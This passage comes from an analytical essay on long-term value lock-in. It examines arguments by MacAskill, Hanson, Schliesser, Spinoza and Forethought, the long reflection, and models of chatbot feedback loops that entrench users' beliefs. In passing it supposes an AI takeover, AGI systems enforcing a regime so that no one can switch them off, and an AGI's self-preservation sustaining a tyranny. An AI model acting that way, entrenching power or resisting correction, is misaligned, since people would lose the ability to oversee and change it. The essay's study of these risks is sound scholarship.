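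**New ideas.** Inventions such as the printing press have often upset established powers. MacAskill expects this to stop at what he calls technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it can. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for floods or epidemics. But technological maturity would do more to prevent disruptive inventions than new moral arguments, which don't depend on new technology. The main arguments against slavery were centuries old before a mass movement took them up. A regime at technological maturity would still have to keep such arguments from spreading, or make sure that nobody with power could be persuaded by them. MacAskill notes, however, that a dictator need never listen to an opposing view.

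### How a short hold on power could become a long one

All of this would be difficult to set up at once, but a ruler could do it in stages. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government first secure their power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, so the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

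It also changes the odds of survival. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, the first period lasts a decade, and each later period lasts twice as long as the one before. Its chance of still being in power after 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, is about 17 per cent. If it faced the same 10 per cent risk every decade, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. If the risk halves each time the period doubles, the chance of survival never drops below about 81 per cent.

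These figures are invented, and no ruler has yet managed more than a few such doublings. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have come closest. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and could last far longer if the United States develops superintelligent AI first and the world's AI-enforced institutions then adopt those values. But Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions have typically lasted only about 19 years.

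MacAskill has little doubt that people would try to lock in their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 there were no Cathars left in Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I then executed Catholics. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to try, since they could enjoy their power for much longer. Even people with good values might think it reckless to leave the future open to fascists. The historical examples are strong evidence that people will attempt lock-in but much weaker evidence that they will succeed, since Mary's restoration of Catholicism, for example, ended with her death after five years.

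### Schliesser's objections

Schliesser's complaint that MacAskill has no measure of how soft a society is also applies to MacAskill's newer work. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate quantifies this hardening, but it is based on his own judgement. A reader commenting on Schliesser's post adds that values were much more diverse before European colonisation than they are now. This is probably true, but views could still change easily in a world with fewer of them.

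Schliesser also thinks that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions. Technology can serve competing values. Writing let some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. People who fear rigid values should therefore ask which institutions prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. The history of Confucianism supports Schliesser, because an examination system did much to make it last. MacAskill could reply that an AGI enforcing a constitution is also an institution, and he writes much more about who holds power in his 2025 essay. But Schliesser is right that technology alone doesn't determine the outcome. If a hundred countries each had their own AGI and none could conquer the others, there might be a hundred rigid societies instead of one.

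One premise of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and let it defend itself. Schliesser thinks it is utopian to expect this of great powers strained by climate change. But rivals do make agreements that suit them both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Vietnam War.

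Lock-in could also happen without agreement. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that if AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than all the others. This avoids the utopian premise, but a nuclear power that saw a rival about to gain permanent control would have a strong motive to stop it, and the result might be a catastrophe instead of a lock-in.

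### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working properly as the systems around it change, which programmers call "rot". MacAskill's example of software that lasts is the video game *Pong*. People can still play a version from 1977, but *Pong* never has to deal with anything new. An AGI that governed a society would have to keep learning, and Hanson doubts that its values would stay fixed while everything else about it changed.

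Reloading the original AGI would partly solve the problem, and firms and nations have no such option because they can't consult exact copies of their founders. But it works only if the original had the intended goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. If the original didn't have them, the AGI might lock in goals that nobody had chosen.

Hanson also denies that immortality would bring anyone to power. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that might produce a world ruler is a single AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he has long doubted that this will happen. MacAskill's later arguments about defence and treaties partly answer this objection because, if they are right, values could last without any one power taking over.

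Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This counts against lock-in that lasts forever, but a billion years is a thousand times longer than the million years in the calculation above. MacAskill's remedies carry a more practical risk, because a world body strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to protect a long reflection on values, might itself become the lasting power he fears.

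### When could it happen?

In 2022 MacAskill put the chance of AGI within fifty years at no lower than 10 per cent, which now looks very cautious. By August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 on one definition. In Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would start within ten years.

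These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Lock-in would also require somebody to control the AI's goals reliably, gain enough power to impose their values, and choose to do it. MacAskill worries that these steps could follow quickly. During an intelligence explosion, governments would have good reasons to adopt widespread surveillance, for example to stop people from making biological weapons, and it would also help them stay in power.

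### Chatbots and their users' beliefs

Values might also become fixed without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn from what people write, people adopt some of what chatbots tell them, and companies then train new chatbots on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench beliefs that users already hold. The danger is that users treat the chatbot's answer as an independent opinion, although it partly repeats their own, and so count the same evidence twice.

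Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy observations and also learns what the AI believes, while the AI pools what the users believe. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The loop amplifies itself when

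(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. When Qiu and colleagues set the product to 0.9, the group's estimate moved towards the truth. At 1.1, every simulation settled on a false value. New observations arrive at a steady rate, but above the threshold the group's confidence in its early errors grows exponentially, so the observations can never correct those errors.

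The mathematical result is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right value. The group may still end up close to it, and with many users the early errors partly cancel out. The users in the model also never talk to one another or notice that the AI is repeating their views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking could pull beliefs back towards the truth. On many moral questions, people don't agree that there is a true value to miss, but they could still become more certain while minority views disappear.

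In a second test, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four controversial topics, such as whether population decline would be good for the young. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" they believed was an expert, although it only summarised their own views. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the copies began in two camps and held almost the same opinion after 200 rounds. Real people may well change their minds less easily than language models playing them.

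Qiu and colleagues also studied WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After OpenAI released new versions, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the drop could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users, or the same users with different tasks. In some cases variety increased over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the chatbots.

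This is early evidence of a possible mechanism, not of lock-in. The covert chatbot that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hardly changed its users' opinions in eight weeks, so a loop like this may work slowly, if at all. Nothing enforces the loop either, so users can stop trusting a chatbot and companies can change how they train it. By contrast, nobody could easily switch off an AGI that controlled the army.

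*Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses "lock-in" for the danger that people who rely too heavily on AI will lose skills and become less able to manage without it. This differs from value lock-in but could make it harder to escape, because people who had stopped forming their own moral judgements would be less likely to notice that the values around them were mistaken.

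## What does each view of moral change imply for lasting values?

A power that could make its values last for a million years would still have to decide whether to do so. That decision depends partly on what would happen to values if it didn't.

Most writers on moral progress don't discuss lock-in, so readers often have to infer what their views imply for it. An early working draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, makes some of the links explicit. It describes many hypothetical civilisations that have avoided extinction, collapse and AI dictatorship for a thousand years, and discusses whether they would all end up with roughly the right preferences. They might instead end up with whatever values bring power, values that depend on how they started, or values that are close to random.

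### If reason leads everyone to the same values

On the most optimistic view, values would settle without anyone enforcing them. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, this would require most people with power to agree on the right values and want to act on them. If that is likely, even a global dictator might do well, because he would eventually work out what was good and try to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read earlier drafts believed this.

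Strong convergence would also make it matter less who inherits the Earth. *Should we expect moral convergence?* points out that if humans died out, aliens, AIs or another intelligent species could reason their way to the same values.

But reason can correct a ruler only if he keeps listening to arguments, and a dictator can ignore them. In his other essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects the people who end up as global dictators to be unusually sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A ruler like that could lock in terrible values even if everyone else would have converged on good ones.

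Locking in today's values would do the most harm on this view, since better ones would otherwise have developed on their own. The draft concludes that if convergence is, say, 50 per cent likely, the best plan is to avoid extinction, collapse and lock-in, and to leave the rest to future people.

Forethought doubts that convergence is this strong. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters can campaign for vaccines alongside someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want. With far better technology, the first campaigner might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any wants, and the alliance would end. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection so far to a ten-metre walk. People who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not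 after a hundred miles. The comparison shows why present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. It doesn't show that reflection drives people apart, because the different directions are an assumption, one that believers in convergence reject.

### If progress is possible but contingent

Kitcher, Buchanan and Powell think that morals can improve under the right conditions, which may or may not arise. If they are right, values might settle, but nobody could count on the result being good. Forethought suggests that the liberal trend may have been a single large shift that could easily have gone another way, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value.

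On this view, an imposed lock-in could last, and might not need force for long. In the nineteenth century the United States government put heavy pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice, even though their ancestors gave it up under duress.

Locking in today's values would probably do great harm. Persson and Savulescu note that if someone had locked in the dominant values of the eighteenth century, we would still have slavery and discrimination against women. A lock-in now would be most likely to preserve wrongs whose victims can't resist, such as the slaughter of about 200 million chickens a day. Forethought adds that future designers might create digital minds that enjoy serving and would never complain, even if their servitude were wrong.

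In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) guesses that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10 per cent as good as it feasibly could be. He thinks that committing today to one vision of the future "would be a great mistake". His estimate is a personal judgement that reflects much more than present values. But whether or not it is right, people who have recently changed their minds about so much are probably still wrong about something.

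If moral progress is contingent, people can also lose what they have gained. A lock-in today would at least keep the abolition of slavery. Someone who holds this view therefore has reason both to protect past gains and to leave room for new ones.

### If the same passions keep returning

In one sense, Spinoza thought human nature was already locked in, since he expected the same passions under any government. But in the preface to his *Theological-Political Treatise*, he argues that people's beliefs keep changing because their situation and passions stay the same.

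Spinoza argues that frightened people seize on beliefs that don't make them less wretched, so they soon lose faith in each one and prefer a new one that hasn't let them down yet. His example is Alexander the Great, who first consulted prophets when he began to fear for his luck at the Gates of Susa. He stopped after defeating Darius, the Persian king, and started again when he lay wounded with the Bactrians in revolt. The same instability leads people to worship their kings as gods and later curse them.

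The same lasting motives that lead people to adopt a doctrine can therefore lead them to abandon it. To preserve its doctrine, a regime would have to keep its subjects' hopes and fears attached to that doctrine through every famine, defeat and epidemic.

A creed can also survive in name after it has stopped guiding anyone. Spinoza was amazed that Christians, who professed love and peace, hated one another so bitterly. He thought only the early church's outward ritual remained. He said that Christians, Muslims, Jews and pagans differed in their dress, their places of worship and the opinions they defended, but otherwise lived the same way. This is surely an exaggeration, but anyone who cites Christianity or Confucianism as evidence that values can last needs to show that the creed kept affecting what people did, as well as what they recited.

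It is hard to preserve values by force once people stop believing in them. In the *Political Treatise*, Spinoza says one person can have another in his power by tying him up, disarming him, frightening him, or doing him such a favour that he would rather please his benefactor than himself. The first two methods control only the body. Fear and favours control the mind too, but only while the fear or hope lasts. A person who promises to obey will also break his word, if he still can, once he decides that keeping it does more harm than good. By this reasoning, a constitution declared permanent binds people only while they fear it or want it.

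Sharp points to a similar limit in the *Theological-Political Treatise*, where Spinoza says that no ruler can make a subject love someone who has injured him. On Sharp's reading, Spinoza also thought that a state can most effectively appear to serve its members' interests by actually serving them. If so, oppressive governments should collapse sooner than good ones. That would be good news for longtermists, because the worst lock-ins would be the least likely to last.

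Even well-meant values could provoke resistance, however. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, connects Spinoza with MacAskill's project. Schliesser starts from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's view that having to act against one's conscience is the worst fate a person can suffer, but needs only the claim that this is very bad and makes people indignant. MacAskill wants open-minded, exploratory values to guide the future, but many people are not open-minded and don't wish to be. Schliesser expects them to find some of MacAskill's aims repugnant, perhaps including his views on human enhancement, and says that Machiavelli and Spinoza teach that such indignation leads to "political resistance, and worse".

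MacAskill could answer that trying to persuade people doesn't force them to act against their consciences. This fairly defends a movement that seeks influence, but not a regime that has locked in its values, because the regime would go on governing people who had come to reject those values. A liberal regime would have to suppress its rebels or give way to them.

History doesn't bear out the hopeful conclusion very well. Schliesser observes elsewhere that conquest produced most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values, so indignation has often failed to undo values that armies imposed. The Ottomans also seemed to have made their doctrine stable. Spinoza thought they had surrounded religion with ceremony, taught that it was wicked even to argue about it, and filled people's minds with so many prejudices that there was no room for doubt. He suspected that the great secret of monarchy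 was to disguise fear as religion, so that people would fight for their servitude as if for their freedom. He said that no approach could be less successful in a free republic. The Ottoman sultans ruled for about six centuries, until 1922. Spinoza's evidence therefore suggests that a creed is hard to preserve unless people are kept from arguing about it.

Six centuries is still short by the standards of value lock-in. In every generation the sultans needed new soldiers, officials and teachers, all of whom had passions of their own. A ruler can't physically restrain a whole nation by himself, so he needs thousands of helpers whose minds he controls through fear or reward. Machines could enforce a constitution without being frightened or rewarded. They could disarm everyone and keep them disarmed, so the regime would survive however much its subjects hated it.

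Designing citizens to approve of the regime, as MacAskill imagines, would undermine Spinoza's argument even more, because the argument relies on a constant human nature, which rulers could then change. In Spinoza's account, a ruler can't order a subject to love someone who injured him, but a ruler who could rewrite emotions could create that love directly. People might then sincerely support a state that did nothing for them, and a government could last without serving anyone.

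One part of Spinoza's argument, the axiom that for any individual thing there is something stronger that can destroy it, would apply to an AGI as much as to a king, so no regime is indestructible. But the axiom sets no time limit, so a regime could last a million years without contradicting it. On Sharp's reading, human subjects wear tyrannies down by striving to preserve themselves. If an AGI's goal were to protect a tyrant's constitution, its striving to preserve itself would presumably help keep the tyranny going.

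On a Spinozist view, we would lose less by locking in today's values than on an optimistic one, because later generations wouldn't have better motives. But Spinoza thought that some states were much better than others, and a lock-in would probably fix institutions as well as doctrines. People in a well-designed republic might lose little, but people under a tyranny would lose their chance to escape it. The view that nothing would be lost requires the stronger claim that every social change is superficial.

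### If values drift

If Hanson is right, values won't settle until selection among cultures becomes strong again. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that AI might strengthen it. Most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life, but they seem readier to let it control the world of AIs, and competition there might be strong enough to end drift. He thinks people could prevent this if they loved AIs enough to protect them from the market, or if they hated AIs too much.

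Values would then converge on whichever ones compete best. *Should we expect moral convergence?* calls this "power convergence" and counts it as a bad outcome, because values that maximise wealth, technology or population may have almost nothing to do with good ones. Hanson worries more about attempts to prevent it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he guesses that values would converge much faster if central powers regulated competition. A power that tried to impose its values permanently would still have to keep the values of its own members and machines from drifting, and Hanson doubts that it could.

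Someone who expects drift seems to have good reason to lock in today's values, since waiting would not improve them on average. The draft on convergence adds that if random values are as likely to be good as they are to be bad to the same degree, the chance of drift makes no difference to what we should do. If there are more ways for things to go badly than well, drifting would be worse than keeping today's values.

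But Hanson thinks today's values are themselves products of drift and are shrinking the societies that hold them. If a government permanently fixed present attitudes to work and family, its population might never stop falling. So fear of drift is a reason to lock in only values that can sustain a society, and Hanson doubts that ours can.

### If there is no standard of progress

People who reject every moral standard can't object that a lock-in would forfeit better values, or defend it for preserving good ones. Even if they are right, a lock-in could still happen, because it depends on power and technology.

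Most anti-realists still accept some standard. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. Anti-realists can then ask whether a lock-in would be a mistake by that standard, but they have little reason to expect people to agree. Forethought imagines two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how far an argument should move them from what they now want.

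Locking in one group's values would then deprive other groups of whatever they could have gained by bargaining. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a few utilitarians want as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly all they wanted. But bargaining also has dangers. For example, one group could threaten to mistreat animals to extort resources from another group that cares about animals.

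Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought think a person with little power could do more by acting as if values will broadly converge than by assuming nobody else's values will ever match theirs and seizing as much power as they can. In their example, someone with a billionth of the world's power might, if very successful, increase it a hundredfold, but this would raise the value of the future by only about a millionth of what full control would achieve. If values do converge, the future would be worth far more, so a small improvement to it would matter more.

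This argument is persuasive for ordinary people but much less so for the head of a government or a leading AI company. Someone who already held a thousandth of the world's power would hold a tenth after a hundredfold increase. Such people are also best placed to attempt a lock-in.

### The five views compared

| View | Would values settle without enforcement? | Could an imposed lock-in hold? | What would locking in today's values cost? |
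|---|---|---|---|
| Reason converges | Yes, on good values, if people can reason freely | Yes, if those in power avoid or suppress argument | A great deal, because better values would have come anyway |
| Progress is possible but contingent | Perhaps, but not reliably on good values | Yes, and people may come to believe in what others forced on them | Probably a lot, especially for those who can't protest |
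| Passions recur | No. Motives stay the same and doctrines keep changing | Oppressive rule by humans should break in time. Machine enforcement or altered motives could make it last | Little under good institutions, much under bad ones |
| Values drift | Only once selection returns, and then on values that compete well | Only if something stops the rulers and their machines from drifting | Little expected moral gain, but possibly the society's survival |
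| There is no standard | There is little reason to expect it | Yes, given enough power | Nothing by a shared standard, though people may lose by their own |

### Waiting or locking in: an illustration

A simple calculation shows how much these differences could matter. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that the best possible values score 1, and that values which make the future no better than an empty one score 0. Today's values score 0.4, and locking them in keeps that score permanently. If people wait, they end up with values that score 0.8 with probability p, and 0.2 otherwise. The expected score from waiting is

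0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which is higher than 0.4 whenever p is greater than one third. A person can therefore think that values will probably get worse and still have reason to wait, because the possible gain is twice the possible loss.

An optimist who puts p at 0.7 expects 0.62 from waiting and should wait. A drift pessimist who puts p at 0.2 expects 0.32 from waiting and should lock in today's values now, provided that they can sustain a society.

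A Spinozist who expects later people to have much the same motives might replace the two outcomes with 0.45 and 0.35. Waiting is then better if p is above one half, but the gain or loss from waiting is at most 0.05. Spinoza himself might have wanted a wider range, because he thought institutions could achieve a lot.

While people wait, somebody might impose worse values. Let q be the chance of this, and suppose the imposed values score 0.1. If V is the expected score without such interference, waiting is worth

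(1 − q)V + 0.1q.

The optimist should still wait if q is below about 42 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent a decade accumulates to that level in a little over a century. The drift pessimist favours locking in whatever the value of q. For a Spinozist who puts p at one half, waiting and locking in are tied at 0.4 when q is zero, so any risk makes locking in the better choice.

A score of 0.1 may be too high, given the kind of person MacAskill expects to seize absolute power. If the new ruler caused so much suffering that the future scored −1, the optimist should wait only when q is below about 14 per cent.

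These figures assume that the imposed values last for the whole future, which they won't if Spinoza is right about human tyrants. Suppose q is 20 per cent, but the regime lasts for only a twentieth of the future before things return to their earlier course. The Spinozist's expected loss from this risk is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.003. If the regime lasts for the whole future, the loss is 0.06, twenty times as much. A lock-in of today's values might end just as soon, and would then protect very little. Whether a Spinozist should worry about any of this depends mostly on whether machines will enforce the values.

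The risk also depends on what people do before any values are locked in. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill argues that if everyone could be sure nobody would lock in their values, nobody would feel pressure to do it first. By the same reasoning, an attempt to lock in today's values would give everyone who dislikes them a motive to strike before it succeeded. The calculation leaves this out and assumes that locking in is certain to work, so it understates the risk of trying.

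## Should any lock-in wait for more moral progress?

Waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to improve their values and nobody imposes worse ones meanwhile. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed the "long reflection" as a way to achieve both. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards do things it couldn't undo, such as settling other star systems.

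### Ten thousand years of debate

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He defines this as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent tyranny. Humanity's first task is therefore to reach "existential security", which *What is existential security?* describes as a state where the yearly risk either keeps falling or stays extremely low. The long reflection comes next, and then humanity sets about fulfilling its potential.

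Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews with MacAskill, who in one imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and in another suggested a million years. He argues that even these periods are short compared with how long humanity might last. If it lasted a billion years, 10,000 years would be the same share of that time as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

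MacAskill wants people to commit to as little as possible during this time, even on how to do moral philosophy. They could still pursue things that seem good on almost any view, such as knowledge, empathy and cooperation. AI systems could offer new arguments, but humans would judge those arguments, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it.

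MacAskill proposes this mainly because people have often been confidently wrong about ethics. Aristotle was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill infers that we probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find just as appalling.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous, since if moral change is random and we have been lucky so far, another thousand years of change could undo our luck. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't random in general, because good arguments influence it. He called their influence a weak force, and said the reflection would give it time to work before anyone did anything drastic. But the experiments with chatbots suggest that time alone isn't enough. People who argued for 10,000 years without any rules to keep speakers honest might just become very good at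 persuading each other.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a different objection, which is that careful, well-meaning people will avoid most terrible outcomes anyway if they end up in control of the future. He worries more about futures in which something goes wrong before such people get control, and a plan to reflect later wouldn't help with those. This is a good reason to work on preventing disasters now, but it isn't a reason against reflecting if we get the chance.

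### Who would enforce it?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that the long reflection would need a world government. Many small local choices add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost, as when cities grow up around the car. Preventing this for centuries would require much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which would make it a lock-in. Schliesser points out that MacAskill himself has doubts about world government, because he fears that it would make cultures too alike.

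One reader who discussed these objections in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that if we ignore the cost of reversing a change, perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible. Somebody would therefore have to decide which costs are too high, which would give them a great deal of power. Another reader imagined that scientists learn to stop ageing within a century. It is hard to believe that people would then accept a ban on living past 120 that lasted thousands of years while philosophers considered the matter.

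Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity would have to make many of the big decisions before the reflection could start. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single state with all the weapons. MacAskill suggests that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence. The reflection is meant to examine choices like these. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* says that proponents would postpone enhancement and large-scale space settlement until the reflection is over. Postponement would solve the problem of enhanced intelligence, and would also rule out moral enhancement in the meantime, but the problem of world government would remain.

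The reflection would require sacrifices from the people living through it. Ten thousand years is roughly 500 generations, and Stocker doubts that all of them would give up new technologies for the sake of people more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Anyone who expected a large reward for settling the galaxy first would have a motive to break the agreement, and everyone else, knowing this, would have a motive to break it sooner.

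As with lock-in, a small yearly risk of breakdown adds up over a long reflection. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the reflection has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting 300 years but almost no chance of lasting 10,000. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.007 per cent. A government that could keep the risk that low would also have much of what it needed to preserve its own values for as long as it liked. This is a strong reason to prefer Ord's timescale of centuries to MacAskill's of millennia.

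Computers might shorten the process. Stocker cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² every second. But people would first have to decide how to build the machine and whose way of reasoning it should follow.

Stocker also suspects that there is no single answer. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good values can be incompatible, as classical and Christian ideals have proved to be. And if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. Anderson's remedy for such bias was to include everyone affected in the inquiry. MacAskill's ten billion participants would largely achieve this, although animals and future people still couldn't take part.

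In *Better Futures*, MacAskill describes a broader goal, "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection is one form it might take. Much of Hanson's objection no longer applies, because viatopia needn't hold the world still for thousands of years. But somebody would still have to prevent any one group from taking over.

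### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill thinks we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. If nobody interfered with competition between cultures, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would win. MacAskill therefore favours free speech, political experiments, and perhaps international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

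The philosopher Karl Popper described a similar problem in 1945. If a society tolerates even people who want to end toleration, they may succeed. In March 1933, with its Communist members in prison or in hiding, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and lets the constitutional court ban parties that seek to overthrow the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won only about 2 per cent of the vote at the previous election, so it isn't obvious that democracy needed protecting from them.

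Rules that keep values open to change aren't neutral either. A reviewer for Prospect agrees with MacAskill that we should promote "meta-values", such as moral exploration, reason and empathy, instead of committing to any particular political, sexual or religious morality. But someone who believes that God has already settled moral questions will see moral exploration as a rival creed.

Fixed rules do less harm if they expire. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living. Madison replied that this would encourage factions and make property insecure. MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep our options open. Countries can also agree to leave a question unsettled. By 1959 seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica. Under the treaty they signed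 that year, they kept their claims but did not pursue them. A similar agreement about other star systems would be harder to keep, because countries would have much more to gain by breaking it.

### Would reflection end in agreement?

MacAskill once hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. In their Forethought paper *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Moorhouse argue that such convergence is unlikely.

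Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence. It would be widespread if it included most people with power, accurate if those people understood what makes a future good, and motivational if they then acted on that understanding. The last condition requires people who would change course if they learned that something else did more good. A woman who would keep giving to the poor even then does not meet it, because she cares about the poor rather than about doing good as such.

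They set this standard because they think near-best futures are rare, so a single serious mistake, for example about digital minds, could lose most of the value. Much of the argument depends on this premise, since someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good can accept far less agreement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give two other reasons to distrust present agreement, besides the fact that health and wealth are useful for almost any aim. First, people have practical reasons to conform, since those with strange moral views may lose friends and business partners. Second, agreement about the next few improvements can hide a later disagreement. Two groups might both want to cure easily treatable diseases and then end extreme poverty, but the next item on one group's list might rule out the other's best future.

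The Forethought essay compares moral reflection to a walk in which people who start together end up far apart. This comparison makes the divergence look faster than it is in the essay's own model. A footnote treats reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows only with the square root of time. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as ten metres, but people who wandered at random for 16,000 times as long would end up only about 127 times as far apart. The model also assumes that people wander independently, whereas people who reflect can read each other's arguments.

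Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter to explain why history seems to lead to our own values. Friends standing along a beach at sunset each see the sun's reflection as a line pointing straight at them. People with other values might see decline in the same history. Total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, might regret that families have shrunk. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were killing more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year.

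Superintelligent advisers could correct many mistakes, but people might ignore them. For example, a man may suspect that after years of ethical reflection he would spend the money for his partner's birthday present on strangers, but he will probably buy the present anyway. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but some selfish wants may have no limit, such as a wish to own more and more galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could earn. This may understate their generosity, because by the same estimate their giving could be 20 to 50 per cent of what they don't reinvest.

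If moral realism is true, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth may be very strange and people may not want to act on it. On some theories, nobody can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. People might then avoid learning which acts are wrong, as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On other theories, people can accept a moral truth and feel no motivation to act on it. This is plausible, given the ethicists who condemned eating meat but still ate it at dinner.

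If anti-realism is true, what is right for people depends on what they would want after reflecting, so there is less of a gap between what is right and what they want. But then nothing leads different people to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that ethics has many "free parameters", such as how to trade pleasure against knowledge or how much weight to give a first intuition. Some readers replied that after reflecting they would want other people to get what they want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare these readers to a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The comparison is a fair warning about particular tastes, but people can wish to let others live as they choose without sharing their tastes.

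### Trade instead of agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Perhaps only a minority, possibly as small as one person in a million, needs to reach the right view and want to act on it. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. A minority who cared about digital minds might likewise pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. Groups can sometimes share the same resources. If one values only bliss and another only wisdom, they could create people who have both.

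Trade works less well between groups for whom twice the resources is always twice as good. Two sects that each want every temple in the universe for their own god have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with environmentalists. Forethought expects more groups to value resources this way once people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants.

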